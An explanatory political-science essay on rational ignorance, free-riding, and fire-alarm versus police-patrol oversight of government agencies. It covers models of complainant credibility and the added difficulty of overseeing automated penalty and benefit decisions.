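# Rational ignorance and fire-alarm oversight when officials make millions of decisions

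## Why citizens leave most official acts unwatched

Rational ignorance, an idea from the economics of voting, means staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than the expected benefit justifies. Fire-alarm oversight, an idea from the study of how the United States Congress supervises government agencies, means looking into an official act only after affected people or groups complain about it. Fire-alarm oversight seems to be a way of coping with rational ignorance. Citizens do not study what officials do, and legislators, whose job it partly is, can examine only a small fraction of it. Perhaps neither group needs to do more if the people hurt by a bad decision will complain.

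When political scientists first argued over this, people made nearly all the decisions. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities now leave many of them to computer systems, which can make millions.

### Downs's calculation

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), an article that previewed his book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that getting information, like any other act, is rational if its marginal return is larger than its marginal cost. The cost is whatever else a person could have done with the time spent getting and digesting the information. The return is the gain from making a better decision than they would have made without it. Downs left aside news that people hear without looking for it, through small talk, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's.

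For voters the return has a catch. Knowing which party would serve them better brings them nothing unless their own vote decides the election. Write *p* for the chance that a person's action changes the outcome, *G* for what the better outcome is worth to that person, and *C* for the cost of finding out which outcome is better. Information is then worth acquiring only if

*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose the right result would be worth $10,000 to a voter who has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected gain is a tenth of a cent. If the voter values an hour at $20, an hour's reading costs twenty thousand times its expected return. To break even, the stake would have to rise to $200 million, or the odds would have to improve to one in 500. Downs allowed that the chance is never quite zero and can matter in a very close race, but he thought that most citizens would be wasting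 their time.

Surveys broadly fit the prediction. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces figures from a 1996 textbook showing that 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, 46% could name their member of Congress, and 28% could name one of their state senators. A minority of scholars hold that such quizzes understate how competently people vote. They may be right about voting, but the quizzes are still a fair guide to whether people watch officials. Someone who cannot name a legislator is unlikely to be following that legislator's record, let alone the penalty notices a government department sent out last week.

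One reply to concerns about voter ignorance is the "miracle of aggregation". Caplan illustrates it with an electorate in which only a tenth of voters know anything and the rest vote at random. In a large electorate the random votes split evenly, giving each candidate 45% of the total vote, so whoever wins most of the informed tenth wins the election. This may be an adequate defence of elections, but it offers little reassurance about particular official acts, because random votes cancel only when everybody is voting on the same question and some of the voters know the answer. Nobody votes on whether the tax office was right to withhold one family's refund, and the family may be the only people informed about it.

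### Apathy and convenient belief

Downs insisted that political ignorance is "not a result of unpatriotic apathy". In the inequality, an apathetic citizen has a small *G* because the outcome hardly matters to them. A rationally ignorant citizen may have an enormous *G* and still not read, because *p* is tiny. If each had the casting vote, only the rationally ignorant one would start reading. This matters for oversight because people held back by a small *p* should begin to pay attention once a decision affects them personally.

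Caplan offers a rival explanation of why voters get things wrong, which he calls "rational irrationality". Rational ignorance assumes that people tire of looking for the truth. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan argues that they often actively avoid it, because they enjoy some beliefs and indulge them when being wrong does them little harm. In his example, each voter would lose $1,000 under protectionist trade policies but gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in them. The expected cost of the belief to each voter is $1,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that their vote decides the outcome, so the satisfaction outweighs the cost whenever *p* is below 1%. Caplan calculates that the electorate can therefore vote for a policy that leaves each voter with a net loss of $990.

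Rational ignorance predicts that people will err in all directions and stay open to correction, while rational irrationality predicts that they will err in the same direction and feel certain. If ignorance is the problem, anything that makes officials easier to watch, as AI tools may, should lead citizens to watch them more. But a voter who likes to believe that everyone accused of benefit fraud is guilty will not use even an easy tool to check that belief. Caplan's evidence concerns beliefs about economics, mostly the gap between what economists think and what the public thinks, so applying it to beliefs about enforcement is a conjecture, though not a far-fetched one.

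### Who pays for the watching

Imagine that a city adds an unlawful $5 charge to a million parking bills. A resident who spent forty hours studying the bylaws could expose the charge and save the public $5 million. If the resident's time is worth $20 an hour, the work costs $800, and the resident's own share of the saving is $5.

Economists call a benefit like this a public good. People can enjoy it without contributing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds this difficulty implicit in Thomas Hobbes's writing on the state and explicit in David Hume's *Treatise*. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails if he backs out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The encyclopedia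 distinguishes cases where a few people do the work and the others benefit from cases where nobody does it. Oversight of a famous minister is probably the first kind, while oversight of routine penalties seems more likely to be the second.

The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In *Street-level epistemology and democratic participation* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin treats Downs's claim about voting as a special case of it. If people learn things largely because the knowledge is useful to them, Hardin argues, we cannot expect them to know much about what their representatives do. He also cites Joseph Schumpeter's view that people with no immediate responsibility for a result will remain ignorant however much complete and correct information is available. On this view, publishing official records will not by itself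 get anyone to read them. Cameron and Gordon apply the point to oversight in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021), where they argue that uninformed voters can free-ride on the knowledgeable oversight that informed voters provide. They add that this is less of a concern if information about politicians takes almost no effort or money to get.

Governments usually prevent free-riding by compulsion, such as taxing everyone to pay for defence. Downs saw little way to do the same for political knowledge beyond civics lessons. It is hard to measure how well informed people are or to agree on how much each citizen should know, and trying to do so would be intolerably intrusive.

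Some people do keep watch. Downs listed those who enjoy being informed, those who expect a very close election, those who want to sway other people's votes, and those who lobby. The last two groups can use what they learn even if their own votes do not decide the election, and many of the people Cameron and Gordon call sentinels come from these groups. A sentinel is anyone who reports official conduct to an overseer: a victim, an interest group, a lawyer, a journalist or a political rival.

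The calculation is different for the affected party, meaning the person or organisation subject to an official decision. The decision usually arrives by post, and the affected party's chance of changing it is far better than one in ten million. If the recipient of a $400 penalty has a one in four chance of overturning it, the expected gain from a challenge is $100. A challenge that takes perhaps three hours, valued at $20 an hour, uses $60 worth of time and is therefore worthwhile. If the penalty were $60, the expected gain would be only $15, and the same challenge would not be worthwhile. Self-interest therefore gives some affected parties a good reason to complain and others none, even when the official was equally wrong in both cases. How many wronged people do complain is an empirical matter. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to others who received the same faulty penalty, and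 an affected party who wins a refund has nothing more to gain from finding out whether the mistake was general.

### The overseer's version of the problem

Legislators, whom voters elect and taxpayers pay to watch officials, face much the same difficulty as citizens. A legislature delegates work to officials because they know more about it, but that knowledge also makes their work hard to judge. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here Congress) hands a task to an agent (here a government agency) and may not get what it wanted. In his account, the arrangement goes wrong when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without getting consent first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check on what it does. Agencies readily meet the first condition. They make "myriad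 decisions", as McCubbins puts it, and responding to each one with legislation would place a heavy burden on Congress.

McCubbins reports an objection from another scholar, Fisher, that members of Congress can free-ride too, because the benefits of oversight are collective goods for them and no single member has much incentive to investigate. Scholars have long disagreed about how bad the result is. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating. The other points to the extensive oversight legislators carry out and assumes it is enough. McCubbins thinks the first camp asks too much of legislators, who have staff, interest groups and private citizens to inform them. Legislators don't need to master the technical detail. They need only enough evidence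 to infer whether an agency is serving their interests, although they still have to judge whether that evidence is accurate.

There are two ways to gather that evidence, and their names come from work by McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz in 1984:

- **Police-patrol oversight:** The overseer examines official acts on its own initiative, usually a sample of them. It is looking for trouble that nobody has reported, like officers cruising in a patrol car.
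- **Fire-alarm oversight:** The overseer waits for affected people or groups to complain, then looks into the complaint. Other people bear the cost of noticing that something is wrong.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire-alarm oversight. It requires a receiving body for complaints, such as a legislator, a tribunal, an ombudsman, an office inside the agency or a team at a private company.

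Whether the person affected raises an alarm depends on which way the official erred. A wrongful action is enforcement against someone the authority should have left alone, and that person may complain. Wrongful leniency is a failure to act against someone the authority should have stopped, and that person will not report it. Cameron and Gordon, drawing on work by Prendergast, compare this to a university course, where students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant's grade is unexpectedly low but never when it is unexpectedly high.

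### When a computer issues the decisions

An automated enforcement decision is a penalty, debt, suspension, removal or refusal that a computer system issues wholly or mainly by itself. Automation most obviously changes the volume of decisions. The US National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service who represents taxpayers' interests, counted about nine million "math error" notices between 1 January and 15 July 2021. These notices change someone's refund or tax bill without an audit, typically after the agency's computers have found a mismatch in the return. The count was unusually high because most of the notices concerned pandemic stimulus payments, but it gives an idea of what checking every decision would involve. Divided among the 535 members of Congress, it comes to about 16,800 notices each, or 86 a day including weekends.

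Errors also follow a different pattern when a program makes the decisions. If one caseworker in a hundred misreads a rule, roughly one case in a hundred is at risk, and a claimant with a different caseworker gets a different answer. A program with the same misreading applies it to every case that fits. If it wrongly penalises 20,000 people out of a million, they will have something in common, such as an income that varies from month to month. This helps an overseer in one respect, because one well-understood complaint can reveal the fault in all 20,000 cases and one correction can end it. But each recipient sees only their own letter, which may not suggest that thousands of others were wrongly penalised for the same reason.

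Automated systems now make some decisions that officials used to make. A caseworker who stops a benefit can later explain what persuaded them, and one who notices that they are sending out many absurd letters may ask a supervisor why. An automated system may keep a fuller record than any clerk could remember, if its designers built it to do so. That record will contain the data that went in and the decision that came out, but it can't include anyone's reasons for thinking the rule suited the case, because nobody considered the case.

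Deterrence also weakens when software replaces the official. Caplan reports an argument, borrowed from the economics of crime, that even very ignorant voters can restrain politicians by heavily punishing the few they catch. To deter a $1 bribe that has a 1% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $100. McCubbins likewise expects agency staff to act with in mind what Congress might do to their programmes and careers. Because software has no career to lose, the threat has to reach the people who specified, bought or run the system, and they may never look at an individual decision.

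All of this also applies when officials wrongly fail to act. A traffic camera that misreads one style of number plate will fine some drivers for other people's speeding and let the speeding drivers go. The wrongly fined drivers receive a letter and may object, but the speeding drivers receive nothing and would have no reason to report the error if they knew about it.

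## The case for relying on complaints

In the 1960s and 1970s, political scientists who studied congressional committees tended to conclude that the committees were neglecting their duty to oversee the executive branch. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, recounts that early case studies found committees spent too little time and effort on oversight to judge agencies' performance or influence their decisions. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics had missed most of the oversight. The critics had looked for inquiries that Congress started itself, found few, and called this neglect. Perhaps Congress had sensibly decided to rely on complaints instead.

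Scholars had offered three explanations for Congress's supposed neglect of oversight. Some thought policy had become so complex that Congress had to hand authority to agencies it could not effectively oversee. Others thought legislators deliberately stayed out of administration to keep politics out of it. A third group blamed Congress for spreading its power among too many committees for any of them to oversee agencies properly. McCubbins and Schwartz rejected all three explanations because they did not think Congress was neglecting oversight. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* traces their idea to Morris Ogul, who in 1976 had noticed "latent" congressional influence where critics saw only inactivity.

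In fire-alarm oversight, as they describe it, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. The system includes district offices that help pensioners find missing cheques and statutes that let residents sue a regulator.

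### Three assumptions about oversight

The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that Congress can use patrols, alarms or any mixture of the two. The second is that legislators want credit for benefits that reach their potential supporters, and want to avoid blame for costs that those people bear. The third is that agencies act as agents of Congress, and especially of the subcommittees that control their legal powers and budgets. The argument depends heavily on this third assumption, since there is little point in alerting an overseer whom the agency can ignore.

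McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that legislators who want any oversight at all will prefer alarms to patrols. They also conclude that Congress will not neglect oversight. It will do little patrolling, but it will build an extensive and fairly effective system of alarms.

The argument is mostly about how legislators spend their time. A legislator on patrol spends most of it reviewing official acts that broke no rule and hurt nobody. Even a violation may have hurt nobody who could vote for that legislator, so finding it earns little thanks. The patrol also misses violations that did hurt supporters, because it can cover only a small sample. A legislator who waits for complaints handles only cases where someone is already upset and may be grateful for help. Alarms may take as much of society's time and money as patrols do, but most of it comes from the citizens and groups who complain and from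 the agencies and courts that deal with them.

A 2020 investigation illustrates how legislators can claim credit. A House subcommittee found that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had approved more than 99.9% of applications to build natural gas projects. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) describes how the subcommittee's chair, Jamie Raskin, issued several press releases, posted a YouTube video and held a hearing called "Pipelines Over People". One viewer of the video wrote that it must comfort people who had already lost a great deal "just to feel heard at last". Raskin earned this gratitude before anyone could know whether the commission would change its practices.

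Newer evidence suggests that legislators respond to alarms as the second assumption predicts. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, used the locations attached to 13 million public comments on proposed regulations. When large numbers of people or groups in a member's district opposed a proposal, the member was more likely to criticise the agency on social media, to ask it privately for information, and to summon its officials before a committee. This supports the model, but it also suggests that complaints may get less attention when few people in the same district share the problem. If a faulty program wrongly penalised 20,000 people spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each member would have only about 46 affected constituents.

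Complainants can also reduce the work of responding. According to Hall and Miler (2008), interest groups that sound an alarm also subsidise the legislators who take it up, and private groups have the advantage in doing so. This shifts more of the burden of oversight onto complainants than the 1984 article described. Legislators therefore get the most help with complaints from groups that have the resources to give it.

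### Why complaints might catch more violations

So far the argument shows only that alarms suit legislators. McCubbins and Schwartz also claim that alarms get officials to comply more with what Congress wanted, and part of this claim rests on arithmetic.

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, 10,000 of them wrong, and a committee's staff have time to examine 1,000. A random sample will turn up about ten errors. Now suppose that 5% of the wronged people complain, making 500 justified complaints, and that another 1,000 people complain without good reason. If the staff pick 1,000 of the 1,500 complaints at random, they will find about 333 errors. In general, if *n* is the number of cases the staff can examine, *e* is the error rate and *j* is the share of complaints that are justified, a patrol finds *n* × *e* errors and an alarm system finds *n* × *j*. As long as there are enough complaints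 to fill the staff's time, alarms find more whenever

*j* > *e*

In the example, two in three complaints are groundless, but relying on complaints still finds 33 times as many errors. The calculation assumes that staff can recognise a justified complaint, which is harder if complainants do not tell the truth. Another 9,500 wronged people do not complain, and the overseer helps them only if somebody checks whether the justified complaints have a common cause.

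The other part of the claim concerns vague laws. Congress often states its goals so loosely that nobody can tell whether an official act, viewed in isolation, violates them. Suppose a law requires an agency to recover overpaid benefits "where reasonable". A legislator reading a sample of recoveries would have little idea which ones broke it. If a seasonal worker complains that the agency treated one good month as typical of the whole year, the legislator has a concrete case and can say whether this is what Congress meant. Courts clarify legal principles in a similar way, by deciding the disputes people bring to them. The argument seems even stronger for automated decisions. A program has to apply a definite meaning of "reasonable", which its designers may have picked without telling the legislature, and legislators may first learn of it from a complaint.

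An obvious objection is that alarms favour individuals and organised groups over the public at large. McCubbins and Schwartz accept that this is the essential difference between the two methods, but deny that it is plainly a defect, because concern for the rights of particular citizens and small groups is a respectable American value. Their reply is fair when the violation is a wrongful action against an identifiable person, but much weaker when everyone bears a little of the harm.

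Alarms can also come late. The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) give this investigation as an example of members using oversight to look good to constituents. They add that oversight after the spill revealed that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had failed to balance raising revenue against protecting safety and the environment. Congress then passed a law reorganising the agency. The alarm led to a general repair, as it can in the model, but a patrol that found the same failure in 2009, before the explosion, would have been much more useful.

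### Deciding who can sound an alarm

McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in articles of 1987 and 1989 that Congress uses administrative procedure to decide who can complain, when, and to whom. People usually defend such procedures as fair to those affected, but in this account they also serve legislators.

An American agency that wants to issue a regulation must usually give notice of its proposal, accept comments from anyone interested, and explain its final decision. Notice prevents the agency from surprising Congress with a finished policy that already has beneficiaries to defend it. Legislators learn from the comments who objects, and how strongly, while there is still time to intervene. Standing, the legal right to bring a case, determines whose objections can reach a judge, and so whose objections the agency has to take seriously.

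Timing matters because Congress may be unable to undo an agency's decision. If the president prefers the agency's new policy to the old one, the president can veto a bill to reverse the change, and either chamber of Congress can also block the bill. MacDonald and McGrath describe the same obstacle and add that it arises most often when different parties control Congress and the presidency. Before the decision is final, a complaint needs only to make the agency hesitate, but reversing the decision a year later may require a new law.

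The designers of an alarm system can favor some users over others. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that Congress can make it easier for particular groups to reach an agency, "enfranchising the interests it wants to help". It can presumably make access harder for others. Notice and comment apply mainly to general rules, but individual penalties raise similar choices. Someone has to decide whether the penalty letter states the evidence, how many days the recipient has to appeal, and whether a charity may complain on behalf of people who cannot. A legislature that leaves these choices to the agency, or to the company that built the agency's software, lets those it should be overseeing design the alarm.

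### Officials who expect an alarm

Officials may avoid violations that could draw complaints, so fire-alarm oversight could do more than correct the violations people report. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) describes a similar effect on elected legislators. They cast many votes that hardly any constituent follows, but Arnold argues that they still consider what constituents would think if somebody told them. A rival, a journalist or an interest group may one day connect a vote to some harm, and a legislator who foresees this will often avoid casting it. Citizens who pay no attention therefore have some control over their representatives, usually without knowing it.

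This is perhaps the best answer to Downs's worry about uninformed voters. Voters do not need to study anything in advance, as long as someone can rouse them and the people in power know it. The same reasoning applies to officials who expect trouble from Congress. Bawn says the prospect of an alarm will by itself deter some agencies from drifting from what Congress wants.

But Arnold's mechanism works only if citizens can perceive an effect, identify the government action that caused it, and see that a particular legislator contributed to that action. An automated penalty easily meets the first condition, since the recipient knows about the missing $400. But the cause may be a setting in a data-matching program. The letter is unlikely to mention that setting, and few people even inside the agency may know who approved it. Officials who doubt that anyone could trace a penalty back to them have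 less reason to fear an alarm, even if thousands of people are angry.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether the prospect of complaints is keeping officials in line. If every official behaved well for fear of complaints, there would be no violations, few complaints and hardly any hearings, and Congress would look much as it would if it had given up on oversight. This is probably one reason scholars still disagree about how much control Congress has, a debate that *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes as "unresolved after decades of research".

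The effects of a hearing are easier to study. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if they had drawn an oversight hearing. Committees may prefer problems that an agency can readily fix, which could explain some of the difference. Selin and Moore are more pessimistic, seeing little evidence that congressional review makes agencies more responsive. They cite research in which officials reacted to review by proposing more extreme policies or by supplying ambiguous, biased or inaccurate information. Officials who anticipate an alarm may therefore improve their conduct, or they may only learn to manage the people who respond to it.

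### An experiment with polluting firms

The best field evidence that complaints change conduct comes from a nationwide experiment in China on firms that broke pollution limits. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned firms to different kinds of citizen appeal whenever the firms violated the standards. Some appeals to the regulator were public, posted on the social media platform Weibo, and others were private. The study made no appeals about firms in a control group.

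Public appeals reduced violations by more than 60%, while private appeals produced only marginal declines, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. When a public appeal had more "likes" and "shares", regulators were 40% more likely to respond in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* reports 1,161 official responses to nearly 3,000 appeals, or roughly 39%.

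One worry about fire-alarm oversight is that officials may attend to people who complain by taking attention away from everyone else. If so, pollution in the experiment should have risen at the firms that drew no appeals. It did not rise enough to offset the improvement at the firms that did, so the appeals seem to have increased total enforcement.

Buntaine and colleagues studied firms, not officials accused of wronging someone, which limits what their results can show about oversight of government. However, the regulators' replies and site visits, which are official conduct, also changed. The appeals also addressed wrongful leniency, which outsiders could report here because they could find out about the violations. By contrast, people outside a tax office usually can't see which returns it should have questioned.

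The gap between public and private appeals is the bigger obstacle to applying the experiment to penalties and benefits. Both kinds of appeal alerted the regulator to a violation, so regulators apparently responded more strongly to public appeals because other people could see them. The published version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests that public appeals shifted regulators' focus from economic growth towards avoiding public unrest about pollution. But a person who disputes a benefit debt normally does so by private letter, and may have good reasons not to post their income details on social media. The experiment provides less support for relying on complaints of that kind. It also didn't test whether people would notice a violation and complain without a researcher's prompting.

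### How much patrolling Congress does

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it makes sense for legislators to rely on alarms, and they predicted that Congress would largely neglect patrols. The prediction has not held up very well. Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1991) documented a large increase in congressional oversight since the early 1970s, which was already under way when the 1984 article appeared. Committees spent more of their time on hearings about agencies, and their staff gathered information on how programmes were working. Hearing counts alone are not enough to show that committees were patrolling, because a committee may hold a hearing in response to a complaint. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering therefore tested the supposed preference for alarms directly in a 2013 article, and they too found more patrolling than the model suggests.

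Selin and Moore studied the two congressional committees with the broadest oversight powers, one in each chamber, from 1999 to 2021. They counted 3,061 hearings, 744 written reports and 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress. Only about 42% of the written reports had any connection to a hearing, so a count of hearings alone would have missed most of the reports.

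These totals do not separate patrols from alarms, and many inquiries combine the two. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. The House committee responded to this alarm by reviewing posts and emails, along with reports from the department's inspector general and material from congressional support agencies. More than two years later, it reported that the agency had known about the misconduct for years. The Accountability Office does seem to do some true patrolling, since some of its documents conclude that an agency "has improved" or has done what Congress asked. An overseer who only answered alarms would presumably reach such conclusions less often.

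MacDonald gives a reason to discount the larger counts of hearings. He read the opening statements from a sample of 365 hearings that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held between 1969 and 2018, leaving out hearings on proposed laws. Close to 45% did not examine any agency's conduct, 46% did so as their main purpose, and most of the others did so as a secondary purpose. One hearing in the first group was about the rising price of car insurance, which no federal agency regulated. The committee's oversight also fell from the late 1980s onwards, with a sharp drop in 1995. The sample covers only one committee, and the decline may not be general, but the findings suggest that some of the apparent patrolling was legislators learning about a subject.

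The Accountability Office's share of the work has also shrunk. It sent the House committee an average of 271 documents a year under the period's first chair and 87 a year in the final Congress. Selin and Moore suggest that legislators may need the Office less now that scholars, journalists and watchdog organisations follow what agencies do. If they are right, Congress has been moving towards the model, since it now depends more on outside observers to tell it where to look.

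Party politics may affect whose complaints get an answer. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, report that committees tend to oversee the executive branch less when their own party holds the White House. Selin and Moore found little sign of this in their two committees. MacDonald and McGrath's study of hearings from 1946 to 2010 complicates the pattern. They found that when one party wins control of both branches after divided government, committees hold a burst of hearings, apparently to revisit what agencies did under the previous president. Someone harmed by a faulty system might therefore get a better hearing after the government that introduced it has left office.

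Even on the most generous count, patrols cover very little of what officials do. Selin and Moore counted about 460 hearings, reports and documents a year. "We can't investigate everything all the time," a former chair of the House committee said, noting that the federal government employs more than two million people. The tax agency alone sent about nine million "math error" notices in half of 2021. Most patrols examine a programme or a policy, so one might well find a fault in the rule that generated the notices, but none is likely to find a particular family's letter unless the family complains.

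## The case that complaints mislead

A family that complains about its tax notice wants its refund, and would probably want it even if the agency had been right to withhold it. Most sentinels have a similar stake in the outcome. The calculation that favoured alarms over patrols depended on staff being able to recognise a justified complaint. If they can't, they may learn very little from complaints, or be misled by them.

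An overseer who has no time to investigate and can't rely on the agency's account has to ask informed outsiders, who may have reasons to misrepresent what they know. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, worked out when an overseer can learn from them anyway.

### When to believe an interested party

Their model represents policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. For a policy on pursuing overpaid benefits, 0 might mean never pursuing them and 1 might mean always pursuing them. The legislature and the complainant each have an ideal point on the line and prefer whichever policy lies closer to it. Everyone knows where the existing policy lies. An agency has proposed a replacement, and the complainant knows its position but the legislature does not.

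The complainant first tells the legislature that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for the legislature than the existing policy, and may be lying. With probability *v*, a third person then reveals the proposal's true position, and a complainant who lied incurs a penalty *t*. Otherwise, the third person reveals nothing and a liar goes unpenalized. The legislature next decides whether to spend resources examining the proposal itself, which is police-patrol oversight. Finally, it accepts the proposal or keeps the existing policy.

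Suppose the legislature's ideal is 0.3, the complainant's is 0.9 and the existing policy is 0.6. The legislature would welcome a proposal below 0.6 and the complainant would welcome one above it, so they disagree about every possible change. Let *t* be 0.1, in the same units as distance along the line, and let *v* be 0.5. If the proposal lies at 0.65, the complainant would gain 0.05 from its adoption. Falsely calling it "better" wins that gain half the time and costs 0.1 the other half, for an average loss of 0.025. If the proposal lies at 0.8, the possible gain is 0.2 and the same lie makes an average profit of 0.05. In general, if *g* is what the complainant would gain by deceiving the legislature, lying pays only when

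(1 − *v*) × *g* > *v* × *t*

With these numbers *g* must exceed 0.1, so calling a bad proposal "better" is worthwhile only if the proposal lies beyond 0.7. A legislature that hears "better" can therefore rule out everything between 0.6 and 0.7. By the same calculation, "worse" rules out everything between 0.5 and 0.6. (Lupia and McCubbins use a simpler rule, comparing *g* with *t* × *v*, which would put the first threshold at 0.65. The 0.7 figure takes into account that a lie gains nothing once somebody exposes it.) The calculation assumes that the legislature will act on a message nobody has checked.

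The legislature still can't be sure the message is true, because the complainant may have wanted the proposal badly enough to lie and risk the penalty. The penalty deters lies that would gain the complainant little, but not those that would gain a lot, which do the most damage. More frequent checking helps a good deal. If *v* rises to 0.8, lying is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 0.4, and this complainant can gain at most 0.3 by falsely saying "better". The legislature could then believe every "better", but it would still have to be wary of "worse", since the complainant gains almost 0.6 by blocking a proposal near 0.

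Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help a legislature to learn from an alarm:

- The complainant faces a penalty for lying.
- Somebody else may verify the message.
- The complainant and the legislature probably want the same outcome.
- Someone who knows the facts has visibly paid a cost to act.

The last condition applies to agencies as well as complainants. An agency that has put a lot of resources into a proposal presumably expects a sizeable change from it, so the legislature can rule out proposals very close to the existing policy. Apart from a few extreme cases, none of the conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself. But if none of them holds, the legislature can learn nothing from alarms. If it also lacks the resources to investigate for itself, Lupia and McCubbins say, delegating to the agency amounts to abdicating.

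Lupia and McCubbins's numerical example shows how little trust protects the legislature when the expected penalty for lying is zero. The legislature's ideal is 0.5, the existing policy is 0.2, and the agency proposes its own ideal, 0.1. The legislature consults a complainant it thinks is 80% likely to share its ideal. The complainant actually sides with the agency and says the proposal is "better". The legislature believes this and accepts a policy 0.4 from its ideal, though the existing policy was only 0.3 away. When they raise the expected penalty, *t* × *v*, to 0.1, the complainant no longer gains by lying and says "worse", so the legislature keeps the existing policy.

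They argue that penalties for lying need not be large or certain, as long as there is some chance that liars will be caught and punished. Catching them is the difficult part. One method is to encourage rival sentinels who would enjoy exposing each other. Another relies on reputation. Thousands of interest groups compete for a few minutes of a legislator's time, and a lobbyist who misleads a legislator may never get that time again. Both methods work best on issues that matter to many well-informed groups.

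Bawn accepted the logic of Lupia and McCubbins's model but doubted where it placed the complainants' preferences. They had developed the model with a case in which the complainants' ideal points lay between those of Congress and the agency. Bawn argued that the groups that gain or lose from regulation are nearly always more extreme than either. Legislators answer to varied constituents and must compromise with one another, and agencies face conflicting pressures, so both end up in the middle. She also thought Congress was more likely to be unsure what its current policy achieves than what such groups want. It knows roughly where the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association stand on air quality, but it may not know exactly what the present standards do.

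If Bawn is right, the legislature can seldom count on shared preferences and has to rely on opponents to check each other. A known bias can still help legislators. If the coal association supported a stricter standard, they would have good reason to believe that the standard was harmless to coal, because the association had nothing to gain by saying so. But such messages are rare, because the association will usually oppose the standard, as everyone expected.

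### How truthful complaints can mislead

Complaints can distort what officials do even if nobody lies. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) assumes that an investigation always discovers the truth, so a client gains nothing by disputing a correct decision. Even then, clients still report wrongful refusals but not undeserved awards.

An official who is 70% sure that a claimant is ineligible for a benefit should refuse it. But suppose the overseer investigates nine in ten complaints and only one in ten of the awards that nobody complains about. Refusing then carries a 27% risk of trouble, because there is a 30% chance that the refusal is wrong and a 90% chance that the overseer will find out if it is. Granting the benefit carries only a 7% risk, because the award has a 70% chance of being wrong but a 10% chance of being checked. An official who mainly wants to avoid trouble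 will grant the benefit.

To correct this, the overseer has to make refusing no riskier than granting, either by cutting its investigations of complaints from 90% to about 23% or by raising its checks on uncontested awards from 10% to about 39%. In Prendergast's model the overseer does some of each. This looks perverse, because it ignores complaints that it has every reason to think are justified and spends time on cases where nobody has reported a problem. It may also let officials take longer over decisions than they otherwise should, because an official who is surer of the facts is less afraid of a complaint. Under one assumption about costs, the overseer investigates more often than it would if clients shared its aims, but corrects fewer mistakes.

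So an overseer may be acting sensibly when it ignores people who are telling the truth, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fire alarms. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, argued that complaints can leave society worse off when clients and overseers want different things, and that restricting them may be efficient. Prendergast (2016), in *Bureaucratic Responses*, went further and claimed that bureaucracies ignore the most credible complaints because they often don't charge for their services.

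The 2003 article's evidence for the leniency effect is mostly anecdotal. Prendergast quotes a press report from 2000 that US tax investigations had dropped sharply after Congress increased its scrutiny of the Internal Revenue Service, because auditors feared for their jobs. The argument also depends on the assumption that officials worry mainly about being investigated. Officials whose superiors count the money recovered have a reason to refuse, and it may outweigh their fear of complaints.

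The people who configure software that issues penalties may have the same fears. Suppose a program sends a penalty whenever it calculates a 70% chance that someone has broken the rules. A manager who is tired of complaints can raise the threshold to 90%. Complaints and wrongful actions will fall, but wrongful leniency will rise, and the people who benefit from it won't complain. The manager's superiors could not tell from the complaints alone whether the new threshold was an improvement. The shift towards leniency can also happen faster than in a human workforce, where officials change one at a time, because a manager can change a program's threshold for everyone in an afternoon.

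A different problem arises when a sentinel complains too much. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014), modelled American courts, where a higher court cannot review every ruling. A sentinel, such as a dissenting judge, an interest group or the government's own lawyer, may signal that a lower court has departed from what the higher court wants, and the higher court then decides whether the case is worth its time. The sentinel never raises a false alarm, because a review would reveal the facts. Cameron and Gordon describe the result as a "boy who cried wolf" problem, although here the departure is always real and the question is how serious it is.

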